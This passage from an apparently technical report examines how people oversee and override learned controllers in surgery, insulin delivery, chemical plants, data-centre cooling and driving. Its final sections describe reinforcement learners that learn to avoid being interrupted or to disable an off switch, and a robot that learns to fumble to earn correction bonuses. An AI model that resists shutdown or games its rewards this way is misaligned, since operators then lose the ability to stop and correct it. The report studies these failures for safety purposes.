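System errors and video problems made up 7.4 percent of the reports but 59 percent of the conversions. Teams gave up on the robot when it stopped or when they could no longer see. For system errors, the shares for the different responses add up to 130 percent, so some teams tried more than one, presumably restarting the robot before giving up on it. The time a restart takes matters much more during bleeding than before the first cut.

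The closest parallel to a policy that makes a wrong move is an instrument that moves without a command. The reports group these instruments with ones that did not respond, and only 9 percent of reports in that group led to a conversion. Teams probably replaced the instrument and carried on. A faulty policy would be harder to deal with because there is no part to replace, though the surgeon could switch it off and steer the same robot by hand.

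Unlike crash files, these reports can be compared with the total number of operations. US surgeons performed about 1.74 million robotic operations from 2007 to 2013, and Alemzadeh and colleagues could identify the type of surgery for 552 conversions, or about one in 3,100 operations. The rate was three times higher in heart, chest, and head and neck surgery than in the more common fields. The true rates are higher, because hospitals and manufacturers don't report everything and many reports lack details.

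Alemzadeh and colleagues point out that a conversion doesn't count as an adverse event in itself, and often it protects the patient. Conversion works because the surgeon can do the whole operation without the robot. Surgeons who leave the clipping and cutting to a policy for years may get less of the practice they need to do this.

### Navigation that misleads the surgeon

More recent reports concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added AI to it in 2021. This case too is only a comparison, because the surgeon makes every movement. If the display is wrong, there is no automated movement to stop or take over, and the surgeon has to distrust the display at a point where the anatomy is hard to see.

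Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a case in which a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two in which patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. The latter two patients have both sued in Texas, and one alleges that the product was "arguably safer" before it was changed. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

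In TruDi's three years on the market before the AI was added, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards the number rose to 100, according to the news site Babel, which summarised the Reuters investigation. The rise doesn't by itself show that the AI was at fault, because the reports aren't meant to establish causes and there is no count of operations from which to calculate a rate. More hospitals may have been using the system, or hospitals may have been reporting its faults more diligently.

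A rise in reports can be misleading. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that reports about surgical robots rose from about 550 per 100,000 operations in 2004–2011 to about 1,000 in 2013, after the manufacturer had changed its reporting practices and the press had taken an interest. Deaths and injuries per operation stayed roughly constant. The TruDi reports justify an investigation, but they can't show that the AI made the system more dangerous.

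### Overriding an insulin pump

Automated insulin delivery systems are adaptive medical controllers, though not robots. People with type 1 diabetes use them every day, mostly without a doctor nearby. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes, and an algorithm adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers. Many systems also update their settings based on the user's recent insulin needs.

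Users of automated insulin pumps often intervene. They announce meals so that the pump can deliver insulin in advance, raise the glucose target before exercise, pause the pump, or switch to manual mode. Some enter meals they haven't eaten, to get more insulin than the algorithm would give. This corrects the controller with false information, and can result in too much insulin if the algorithm was about to increase the dose anyway.

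Pausing the pump has the same weakness as stopping a surgical robot, because insulin already under the skin goes on working for hours. Suppose a user's glucose is 6.0 millimoles per litre and falling by 0.1 a minute. It will reach 3.9, the usual threshold for low glucose, in 21 minutes, and pausing the pump will do little by then. The effective intervention is eating sugar, which bypasses the controller. Sugar takes about 15 minutes to work, so the user has about 6 minutes to notice the alert and eat some. Leaving the pump off too long is also dangerous, since a lack of insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

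Trials have mostly recorded how long people left the automation on, not how often they overrode it. In a six-month US trial that Sue Brown, Boris Kovatchev and colleagues published in 2019, 112 people used an automated insulin system and 56 used a pump that they adjusted themselves. The automation was on for a median of 90 percent of the time. The other 10 percent also includes periods when the sensor wasn't working, so it doesn't measure overrides. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61 to 71 percent with the automated system and stayed at 59 percent in the other group.

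Outside trials, some users give up on the automation because it needs so much help from them. Laurel Messer and colleagues reported in 2020 that 28 of 92 young people who had started on an early commercial system stopped using its automatic mode within six months. They complained about the alarms, the sensor calibrations and the time it took to keep the system working.

The bionic pancreas, by contrast, removes most of the overrides. The user enters a body weight and announces each meal as usual-sized, smaller or larger. The device works out the doses from glucose readings, and users can't change them. In a 13-week trial published in 2022, average blood sugar, measured as HbA1c, fell from 7.9 to 7.3 percent among 219 users and stayed at 7.7 percent among 107 people who continued their usual care. Severe low glucose was more frequent with the device, at 17.7 events per 100 person-years against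 10.8, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial didn't include a version that allowed overrides, so it can't show whether users would have prevented some of those events or caused more.

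## Industrial plants run by learned controllers with operators standing by

Many industrial processes respond to commands as slowly as blood sugar responds to insulin injected under the skin, so an operator watching a distillation column or a cooling plant usually has time to act. The difficult parts are telling whether an unusual command is a mistake and then running the process without the controller.

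### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber in Yokkaichi, Japan. One ingredient is butadiene, which a distillation column separates from other hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. The liquid in the column has to stay at a steady level, but rain or a sudden change in temperature can upset it. The column runs partly on steam and partly on waste heat from other processes. The waste heat saves money, but its supply varies. The plant's automatic control could not handle all of these changes. In a 2026 talk covered by Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura said operators had adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

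In August 2020, JSR, then the plant's owner, and Yokogawa, which supplies its control system, set out to train a policy to run these valves. They used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries out actions and learns which ones earn a high score. The algorithm practised on a simulator of the column and needed only about 30 learning trials, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Chemical Processing by a Yokogawa vice president. Engineers then compared the policy's choices with live data and past plant data, including data from times when something had gone wrong. According to Yokogawa (2022), they also checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with the policy's instructions. If the engineers could not explain what the policy did, they went back to training.

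In the six-month approval phase that followed, operators read the recommended valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, they would have made about 17,500 decisions. The companies' accounts do not include how many recommendations operators rejected, which would have shown how often they disagreed with the policy.

On 17 January 2022, the policy took direct control of both valves. It ran continuously for 35 days, until the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance. No operator took over, and all the product met its specification. The trial resumed after the shutdown and continued for about a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the policy, and that the policy used 40 percent less steam than manual control. In 2026, Sakura said the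 policy had been operating for more than four years without model-related problems.

The 40 percent refers to the steam the plant had used to maintain the liquid level, not to the energy use of the whole plant. It is also a before-and-after comparison, so a better supply of waste heat could explain part of it. The plant probably did not run on a single policy for all four years. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa praised the model's ability to stay in use after changes to the plant, but its later customer story, *"A world's first" is now routine*, describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022.

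All these accounts come from the vendor or its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage of Sakura's talk. They are still some evidence that the controller works, because a company is unlikely to leave a policy in charge of a continuous process for four years if it keeps spoiling the product. But neither company has much reason to publicise problems with it.

### Operators who phoned before stopping it

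A member of the plant's staff told Yokogawa that during the 35 days he "received several calls" from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The run continued, so he presumably told them to leave it on.

The operators could stop the policy, but they asked for permission first. The trial would count as a success only if the policy ran the column for at least 30 days, so they had a reason to hesitate. The absence of takeovers therefore reflects the pressure to keep going as well as the quality of the policy.

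Asking permission also takes time. Suppose, as an invented example, that the level is 10 percentage points short of an alarm and drifts toward it by one point every 3 minutes. The operator has half an hour, so a five-minute phone call does little harm. If an upset moves the level by one point every 20 seconds, the alarm sounds after 3 minutes and 20 seconds, while the operator is still on the phone. A clear rule that anyone may stop the policy without asking would remove the delay but cause some unnecessary stops.

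The run does say something about the policy's reliability. If serious problems occur at random at a rate of λ per day, the probability of seeing none in *T* days is

$$e^{-\lambda T}$$

This falls below 5 percent when λ*T* is more than about 3. Thirty-five days without a problem therefore make it unlikely that problems occur more often than once every 12 days. Four years make it unlikely that they occur more often than once every 16 months, provided the companies noticed and disclosed them all. That is a good record for a controller that saves steam, but safety engineers often worry about events that might happen at a plant once in several decades.

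Like SRT-H's eight operations, Yokkaichi's trouble-free run provides no evidence of how well its operators would take over in a failure.

### What the operators would go back to

ENEOS set fixed rules that limit what the policy can command, and kept the plant's existing alarms and interlocks working. Operators can switch the policy off and return to conventional operation. Sakura said that the model was "never the only safety barrier." This setup resembles the one in *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), Japanese guidance from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes that includes the Yokkaichi project among its seven cases. Its diagrams place fixed logic and a human decision between the learned component and the plant, and keep the interlocks and alarms independent of that component.

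A fixed limit blocks only valve settings that are never acceptable, so the operator or an interlock has to handle a setting that is normally fine but wrong at that moment.

An operator and an interlock protect a plant much better if their failures are independent. If the operator misses one dangerous error in 10 and the interlock independently fails to stop one in 100, one error in 1,000 gets past both. But if one dangerous error in 200 comes from a faulty level sensor that the policy, the operator and the interlock all rely on, about one in 170 gets through. Better operator training would hardly change that figure, but a separate sensor for the interlock would.

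At Yokkaichi, "conventional operation" of these two valves means operation by hand, because the older automatic control was not good enough. The plant therefore depends on a skill that its operators no longer use every 15 minutes. Staff told Yokogawa that they learn new techniques by watching the policy, but watching doesn't give them practice. The companies also cite the retirement of experienced staff as a reason for automating, so some future operators may never have run the column themselves.

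One remedy is to run the column by hand for a day each month, which would keep the plant's operators in practice and regularly test whether the takeover works. If the policy uses 60 units of steam a day and manual control uses 100, a 30-day month would take 1,840 units instead of 1,800, or 2.2 percent more.

### Approval as a chore

Google also began with recommendations. From 2016, a system built with its sister company DeepMind suggested settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and operators vetted and applied them. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators learned from the suggestions, for example to spread the cooling load across more equipment, but found that applying them took too much effort and supervision.

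By 2018, the system was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes it collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system discarded low-confidence settings and any that broke the operators' safety limits, then sent the best remaining ones to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own limits. Operators could switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time. Gamble and Gao report that savings grew from 12 percent to around 30 percent in nine months.

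Operator approval probably suited Yokkaichi better than a data centre because operators at Yokkaichi were already setting the valves by hand, so reading a recommendation first added little work. In a data centre that conventional rules can run, each approval is an extra task. People who approve thousands of good suggestions may also stop checking them properly, which is a form of automation complacency.

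*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, proposes a "shadow mode" instead. The policy receives live sensor data and computes its decisions, but the software only logs them for comparison with the existing controller's. This is safer and takes less effort than operator approval. However, the plant never responds to the policy's decisions, so nobody learns how the policy handles conditions its own earlier decisions created. An approval phase provides that information, as long as the operators accept most of the recommendations.

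*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that critics faulted Google's earlier claim of a 40 percent reduction in cooling energy because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, since it might be a form of predictive control. The distinction makes little difference to the operators, who supervise neural networks that learned from data in either case.

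### What went wrong in two cooling trials

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) are much more open about failures in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They tested a related system, BCOOLER, on the chillers (large refrigeration machines) of a university campus and of a commercial complex with shops, flats and a clinic. In each three-month trial, BCOOLER and conventional rules supplied by Trane, a building-control company, controlled the plant on alternate days. BCOOLER used about 9 percent less energy than the rules at the first site and 13 percent less at the second. The researchers worked for DeepMind, Google and Trane, but comparing alternate days in similar weather is fairer than comparing energy use before and after a new controller is installed.

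An operator would not have been able to see one early fault, in which the model predicted energy use quite accurately without using the settings it was supposed to choose. It had been trained on records of control by the conventional rules, which rarely changed many of those settings, so it could predict well from the weather and the building's load alone. The team found the fault by testing the model on questions to which experts knew the answer, such as what happens to energy use when one of two chillers switches off at low load.

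Once BCOOLER was running, it sometimes produced no command because its limits conflicted. Facility managers had helped write 59 limits on its commands and 24 on the resulting temperatures, flows and other readings. Hypothetically, one limit might require two pumps in hot weather while another allows only one during maintenance. Staff traced the conflicts and relaxed the unnecessary limits. They found other unnecessary limits by comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the conventional rules, which sometimes took actions forbidden to BCOOLER.

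Sensor readings also froze, jumped or stopped arriving. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but the team found some only by watching BCOOLER closely or noticing that it had lost control of the plant.

BCOOLER was automatically removed from control if it broke a limit by too much or could not find a permitted command. Trane and the researchers could also switch it off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and a person at Trane then had to switch it back on. This arrangement is sensible because it makes the system easy to stop but requires someone to think before restarting it. Luo and colleagues do not report how often anyone switched it off.

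The alternating days tested the return to conventional control, perhaps 45 times per site. These handovers were planned and took place in calm conditions, so they show that the switch worked but not whether staff would have used it at the right time. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover from their comparison so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. A bad policy's effects may likewise remain in the plant for a while after it is switched off, and this delay is part of $t_{effect}$ in the time condition.

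### Commands that only look wrong

Some of BCOOLER's actions could easily have prompted an unnecessary intervention. At one point, the water supply had to stay at or below 45°F (7.2°C), but BCOOLER set a chiller to 47°F (8.3°C). The sensor inside the chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the main pipe, so the water in the main pipe measured exactly 45°F. BCOOLER had learned to correct for the difference. An operator who noticed only the chiller setting would have seen a violation and lowered the setting, wasting energy.

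Once a technician recalibrates the sensor, the same setting becomes a real violation until BCOOLER adjusts. Luo and colleagues recorded sudden jumps in readings after recalibration. A routine repair can therefore disturb a learned controller even when no one means to intervene.

BCOOLER also experimented in 5 percent of its decisions, choosing a promising but uncertain action to learn from the result. It made a decision every five minutes, so it ran about 14 experiments a day. An experiment and an error may look alike to an operator. Labelling the experiments on the operator's screen would be an easy improvement, although the operator would still have to judge whether a particular experiment was a bad idea.

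### Operators who overruled the controller

Power stations have used recommendations from learned models for years. *DeepThermal* (2021) describes a system for Chinese thermal power stations and shows an operator consulting its recommendations while adjusting the combustion. GE's *Why Neural Networks Are No-Brainers for Power Plants* reports a 45-day test in which a neural-network optimiser was in control 95 percent of the time and people were in control for the remaining 54 hours or so. As with insulin pumps, time in control does not show how often people overruled the controller.

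A better count comes from factories that make polymer parts for cars. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, describe a system by Liveline Technologies, their employer, which has been in production since 2023. It regularly trains several policies for each product in a simulator and selects the one with the highest score:

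$$S = 0.3\,R + 0.2\,C - 0.5\,D$$

Here *R* is the reward earned in the simulator, *C* measures how reliably the product stays within its specification, and *D* is how far the policy's settings depart from those the operators used. Gu and colleagues call the last part the operator-trust term. If all three are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, an unusual policy with *R* = 0.9, *C* = 0.8 and *D* = 0.5 scores 0.18. A more ordinary policy with *R* = 0.7, *C* = 0.6 and *D* = 0.1 scores 0.28, so it ranks higher even though the simulator predicts worse results from it.

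When Liveline removed this term at one plant for six months, operators overrode 23 percent of the policies, although every policy had met the targets for accuracy and consistency. The sample was 15 policies, but 23 percent of 15 is not a whole number, so the percentage may refer to a slightly different total, such as 3 out of 13. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 5 to 50 percent. Gu and colleagues do not give the override rate with the term in place, so the size of the term's effect is unknown.

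They also do not report whether the operators were right to reject the policies. The policies might have damaged a machine or made bad parts, in which case the operators caught errors that the automated tests had missed. But the operators might also have rejected improvements only because they were unfamiliar. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) warns that operators may be less willing to accept a good policy if its patterns differ from the rules they know.

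There is a reasonable case for the operator-trust term, which penalizes unfamiliar settings. A policy is useless if operators switch it off, and a simulator is usually more accurate near settings the plant has used. But the policy at Yokkaichi made valve movements that its operators would never have thought of, and a strong penalty might have eliminated it before it reached the column. ENEOS instead gave its operators six months to get used to the policy.

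The published formula for the term also has a weakness, because it averages the differences between the policy's and the operators' settings before removing the sign. A policy that alternates between 5 degrees too hot and 5 degrees too cold would therefore have an average difference of zero, although operators would surely notice.

A conventional controller runs in parallel with a Liveline policy and takes over when an operator overrides the policy or when its settings go out of range. In the company's comparison, which is at least partly simulated, the conventional controller scored 3.05 for consistency and the learned policies scored between 3.37 and 3.81. All of these scores are well above the 1.33 that manufacturers commonly accept, so operators lose little by switching too early. During an early deployment, operators switched to the conventional controller when the policy's settings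 went outside the range they were comfortable with, and production continued. This is direct evidence of a successful intervention, although it comes from the company's own records.

### Where learned control stands in late 2026

Learned control has moved beyond trials and is now sold in ordinary products. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that the new version of its plant control system supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard. The new version went on sale on 19 November 2026. Liveline says it manages over 200 pairs of simulators and policies on 10 production lines.

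The evidence for cooling is growing more slowly. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14 to 21 percent from a learned controller in a working data centre in 2025. For commercial buildings, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still relies on the two BCOOLER trials and notes that they were not a lasting rollout. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) says that researchers who report accurate predictions rarely measure how much energy those predictions save.

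No public accident investigation appears to have found that a learned controller caused an accident in an industrial plant, or that an operator tried and failed to stop such a controller. In the companies' own statements, Gu and colleagues report no safety incidents due to learned control, and Sakura reports no problems with the model. But few plants let a learned policy control equipment directly, and ENEOS chose a task where the worst likely result was poor product or wasted steam. An investigator might also record a bad command as an ordinary control failure without asking whether it came from a learned controller. For now, the most useful evidence on failed interventions in plants comes from accidents under conventional control.

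### Milford Haven and the alarm flood

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, which had no learned controller. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

Operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven had hours to respond, but the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. Liquid kept flowing into a column and could not get out. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the control-room screens did not give the operators an overview of the process, and too many alarms made their response less effective. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

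In the last 11 minutes, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. If an operator needs 30 seconds to read and understand an alarm, two operators can deal with about 43 in that time. If they took the alarms in random order, they would have about a 16 percent chance of reaching a particular alarm that could have revealed the cause. Twice as many operators would raise this only to 31 percent. Sorting the alarms by importance would help far more, but the sorting software would need accurate data on which valve is open.

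A learned controller could make such a situation worse. It would receive the same false valve position as the operators, and might compensate for the resulting changes so well that nobody noticed a problem until it could adjust no further. BCOOLER compensated in this way for a misreading sensor, though without harm. Operators could spot a hidden fault earlier if their screens showed how far the controller had moved from its usual settings, as well as whether the process was on target.

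The policy is also most likely to switch itself off when the plant is already in trouble. BCOOLER switched off when it broke a limit by too much or had no permitted command left, and a failed sensor can cause either. In a cooling plant or a Liveline factory, a conventional controller takes over, so the operator can concentrate on finding the fault. If the policy at Yokkaichi stopped during an alarm flood, the operators would have to run two valves by hand while dealing with the alarms. A simple automatic fallback that wasted steam but kept the level safe would give them time to find the cause.

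## What a controller learns from being corrected

An operator who overrides a plant controller changes what the plant does over the next few minutes. If the override also enters the controller's training data, it can change what the controller does for months, including when another operator is on duty. The controller may then no longer need the same correction, but it may also learn the operator's mistakes.

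### When the learning happens

Some controllers learn during operation, so a correction can change the policy within minutes. Others keep a fixed policy while they run, and engineers later retrain it on recorded data and release a new version. Learning during operation is faster, but nobody tests the changed policy before the controller uses it. The experimental speed function, for example, learned from drivers' accidental interventions. With retraining, a driver may have to keep correcting the same error until the next version arrives, but that version can draw on corrections from a whole fleet.

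Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company retrains its system between versions. An automatic critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records, and the company generates better alternatives as training data. It tests the retrained system in simulation and releases it after a safety review. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also lists feedback from riders and communities as an input. Neither account mentions takeovers or remote workers' answers as training data.

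Industrial plants differ more in how their controllers learn. BCOOLER learned while running the chillers, whereas Liveline trains new policies in a simulator. Yokogawa mentions a new version of the Yokkaichi policy but doesn't mention any learning between versions. None of these companies reports using operators' overrides as training data.

### Why good driving makes poor training data

The simplest way to learn from a person is imitation. Engineers record an expert and train a policy to choose the same action in the same situation. But a good driver rarely gets into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of getting out of it. When the policy makes a small mistake, it reaches a situation that isn't in the recordings and is likely to make another.

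Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Suppose that a run has *T* steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and that the policy departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. If *J* is the expected cost of a whole run, then

$$J_{policy} \le J_{expert} + \varepsilon T^2$$

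For ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the bound allows an extra cost of up to 100, the maximum possible over 100 steps, so it does not rule out a policy that fails at every step. The actual cost depends on how quickly the policy recovers from mistakes. On average, a policy that never recovers from its first mistake spends about 37 of the 100 steps in error, while one that recovers immediately spends one.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

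1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of those situations with the right action.
4. Add the labels to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and go back to step 2.

After the last round, the engineers keep whichever policy did best in validation. Ignoring constants, the bound becomes

$$J_{policy} \le J_{expert} + u\,\varepsilon T$$

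Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can correct the mistake within a step, *u* is about 1, and the extra cost in the example falls from 100 to 1. If the mistake is irreparable, *u* can be as large as *T*, which brings the bound back to 100. DAgger's guarantee is therefore strongest where an expert could take over and fix the mistake, and offers little for a cut artery or a car that is already too close to brake in time.

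ε also has a slightly different meaning in each of the two bounds. In DAgger's bound, it is the error in the situations the learner gets itself into, which may be harder than those the expert encounters. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, cautions that the bounds rest on assumptions and do not guarantee performance with limited data.

DAgger nevertheless did well in practice. Ross and colleagues trained a policy to steer a kart in a video game, on a track floating in space. With plain imitation, more laps by the human expert did not improve the policy, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a second game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy trained by plain imitation never learned what to do when it was right up against one, and it often got stuck. SRT-H, the gallbladder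 robot that surgeons can correct by speech, trained on staged errors to avoid this problem.

### Letting the person decide when to take over

DAgger is awkward for a human expert, who has to give the right action while the policy is steering. A driver would turn the wheel and feel no response, or only an intermittent one in a variant that switches control at random. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people adapt to this apparent lag, which degrades the labels they provide. The method can also be dangerous because a 
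half-trained policy is driving.

In the human-gated version, the policy drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes over, steers back to safety without interruption and returns control. Only the recovery goes into the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars, with a safety driver on board. In about a kilometre of driving per method, the policy trained by plain imitation left the road six times and had one collision. DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, and the human-gated policy did neither. The researchers warn that there was too little driving for firm statistical conclusions. The difference in road departures suggests that the human-gated policy is better than plain imitation, but its difference from DAgger is too small to show which of those two is better.

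The timing of the takeovers was also useful. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and the researchers recorded how much these disagreed at each takeover. They averaged the values from the last quarter of the takeovers to set a threshold. In simulation, cars that started in situations where disagreement was above the threshold had 12 times the collision rate of cars that started below it. Most people supervising the tunnel robot wanted it to ask for help, and a controller could use such a threshold to decide when to ask.

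Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the method is unsuitable where people cannot spot danger and react quickly. The policy also gets no correction for hazards that people miss, a gap also found in road recordings.

### Late and unnecessary takeovers

Ordinary drivers' takeovers are harder to learn from than an engineer's demonstrations. Drivers often react late, and a policy that copies them learns to brake just as late. Drivers also take over when nothing is wrong, and copying those takeovers can make the policy less likely to repeat a good manoeuvre.

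Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, tackled both problems with 11,162 takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each recording runs from 30 seconds before the takeover to 30 seconds after it. About 69 percent of the original logs concerned navigation or lane changes, and 22 percent avoiding obstacles.

For each moment in the six seconds before a takeover, the researchers generated more than 130 alternative paths. Five started the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. Nearly all the rest were the policy's own plans and variations on them, included in case the takeover had been unnecessary. A separate model, trained on expert driving and the takeover records, scored the paths. If one scored clearly higher than what the car and driver had done, it became the training target. This happened about a third of the time in a sample of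 the training data.

The researchers then tested the retrained policies in 587 simulated scenes reconstructed from other takeovers:

| Policy | Scenes completed successfully | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 416 | 70.87% |
| Retrained to copy the recordings | 442 | 75.30% |
| Retrained on the selected paths | 479 | 81.60% |

Even crude copying of the drivers' responses improved results overall. It did slightly worse than the original policy when another car cut in, but the difference was only five scenes and may be due to chance. Replacing the recorded path whenever any alternative scored higher also gave a slightly lower success rate than the selective method, so the drivers' responses were often worth keeping.

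These results come from a simulator in which the other vehicles followed their recorded paths and did not react to the car. All the scenes came from takeovers, so the test cannot show whether ordinary driving got worse.

Other teams have retrained driving policies on takeovers. *TakeAD* (2025) has the policy copy an expert's interventions, as in DAgger, then trains it to prefer the expert's choices to its own. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) adds trial-and-error practice in reconstructed takeover scenes. Ren and colleagues note that the takeovers in *TakeAD* came from simulation.

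### How good the corrections are

In a simulated task, researchers can estimate how good each correction was. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people experienced in operating robots remotely supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three handling tasks. They produced about 2,000 trajectories in 24 runs. The human action was better than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The range apparently reflects differences between participants.

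"Better" here means rated higher by a learned critic, a model that estimates the value of an action in a given situation. The researchers trained the critic alongside a separate reference policy for each task. The robot earns a reward only when it completes the task, and the reward counts for less the later it comes, so actions that lead to a faster finish have higher values. If a reward of 1 shrinks by 1 percent per step (an invented figure), an action that leads to success in 50 steps is worth 0.61, and one that takes 60 steps is worth 0.55.

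Nobody observed what would have happened if the robot had carried on, so the critic could be wrong. It might also undervalue a sound correction by someone aiming for a different grasp from the reference policy's. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people and trained policies often used different solutions, such as gripping an object from the left or from the right.

By the critic's estimate, 30 percent of the stretches under human control left the robot further from its goal. People also tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while rather than after a single bad move. The robot's last action before a takeover may therefore not have caused the trouble.

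Q-OIL uses corrections as hints about what to try. The robot learns by trial and error and receives a small bonus for actions taken under human control, so it tries similar actions more often. The task reward still determines which of them it keeps. Training also weakly encourages the robot to copy the person. As corrections become rarer, they make up less of the training data and the bonus has less effect.

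The bonus could easily teach the robot to get into trouble. Suppose that a good grasp leads to a situation worth 0.8, while a clumsy one leads to a human correction worth 0.6. The correction also earns a bonus of 0.5, and value shrinks by a tenth with each step back in time. If one critic handles everything, it values the clumsy grasp at 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.99 and the good grasp at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The robot learns to fumble so that someone will help. Q-OIL uses two critics to prevent this. One includes the bonus when it judges the correction itself, but it takes the value of later steps from the other, which counts only the task reward. The clumsy grasp is then worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the robot prefers the good one. (The numbers are invented.)

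Teegavarapu and colleagues also used Q-OIL on real robots in the laboratory. In one task, a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. It succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts after training with Q-OIL, and in none after training with a more conventional method. People were in control for 18 percent of the training steps with Q-OIL and 25 percent with the other method. Both methods learned from corrections, so the comparison shows that the way a robot uses corrections matters, but it does not measure how much the corrections themselves helped.

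### Learning to avoid being stopped

A controller that learns from reward can instead learn to avoid the situations in which people stop it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for going out to carry boxes in. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone switches the robot off outside and carries it in, so it receives no reward. Going outside therefore yields 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors even though its owner would rather have the boxes brought in.

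Whether it learns to stay indoors depends on the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard ways of estimating the value of an action from experience. To value going outside, Q-learning looks at the best action available next, whether or not the robot took it. Sarsa looks at the action the robot actually took, including a forced one. Applied to the warehouse, and ignoring any discount for delay, they give:

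| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a box in, once outside | 1 | 1 |
| Switching off outside | 0 | 0 |
| Going outside | 1 (the better of the two) | 0.5 (the average of what happened) |
| Sorting boxes inside | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| What the robot learns to do | Go outside | Stay inside |

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa does not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. When someone interrupts the agent, the update uses the action that the agent's own policy would have chosen instead of the forced one.

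The proof for Q-learning requires a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and bounded rewards. The algorithm must reduce the size of its updates at a suitable rate and gradually stop experimenting, while still trying every action in every situation infinitely many times. Interruptions therefore cannot be certain from the start, though their probability may approach 1 over time. The software must also record an interruption as an action the robot was forced to take. If it records "it rained and I stopped" as an event in the environment, Q-learning arrives at 0.5 too. Even when all these conditions hold, the bias disappears only in the limit, so a robot may avoid interruptions for a long time.

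The theorem assumes a finite set of situations that the controller can revisit forever. A car with cameras does not meet that assumption, so the theorem does not directly cover the controllers on the road. Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data can introduce its own bias. If people mostly step in when things go wrong, the remaining data will make the policy look better than it is.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the Q-learning result to any change a supervisor makes to the agent's actions. It also showed that one version of Sarsa ignores interventions, even though Sarsa learns from the policy it is following, so learning this way does not determine whether an algorithm takes interventions into account. Algorithms that directly search for the policy with the highest total reward do take them into account. In a small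 simulated grid, one such algorithm and ordinary Sarsa both learned to disable the off switch, while Q-learning left it alone.

An algorithm that ignores interventions can also ignore other differences between its commands and what happens. In a second grid, the agent could pick up a drink that made its later moves partly random. Q-learning took the drink, while the two algorithms that had disabled the switch avoided it. A plant controller that learns as Q-learning does might likewise fail to allow for a sticking valve.

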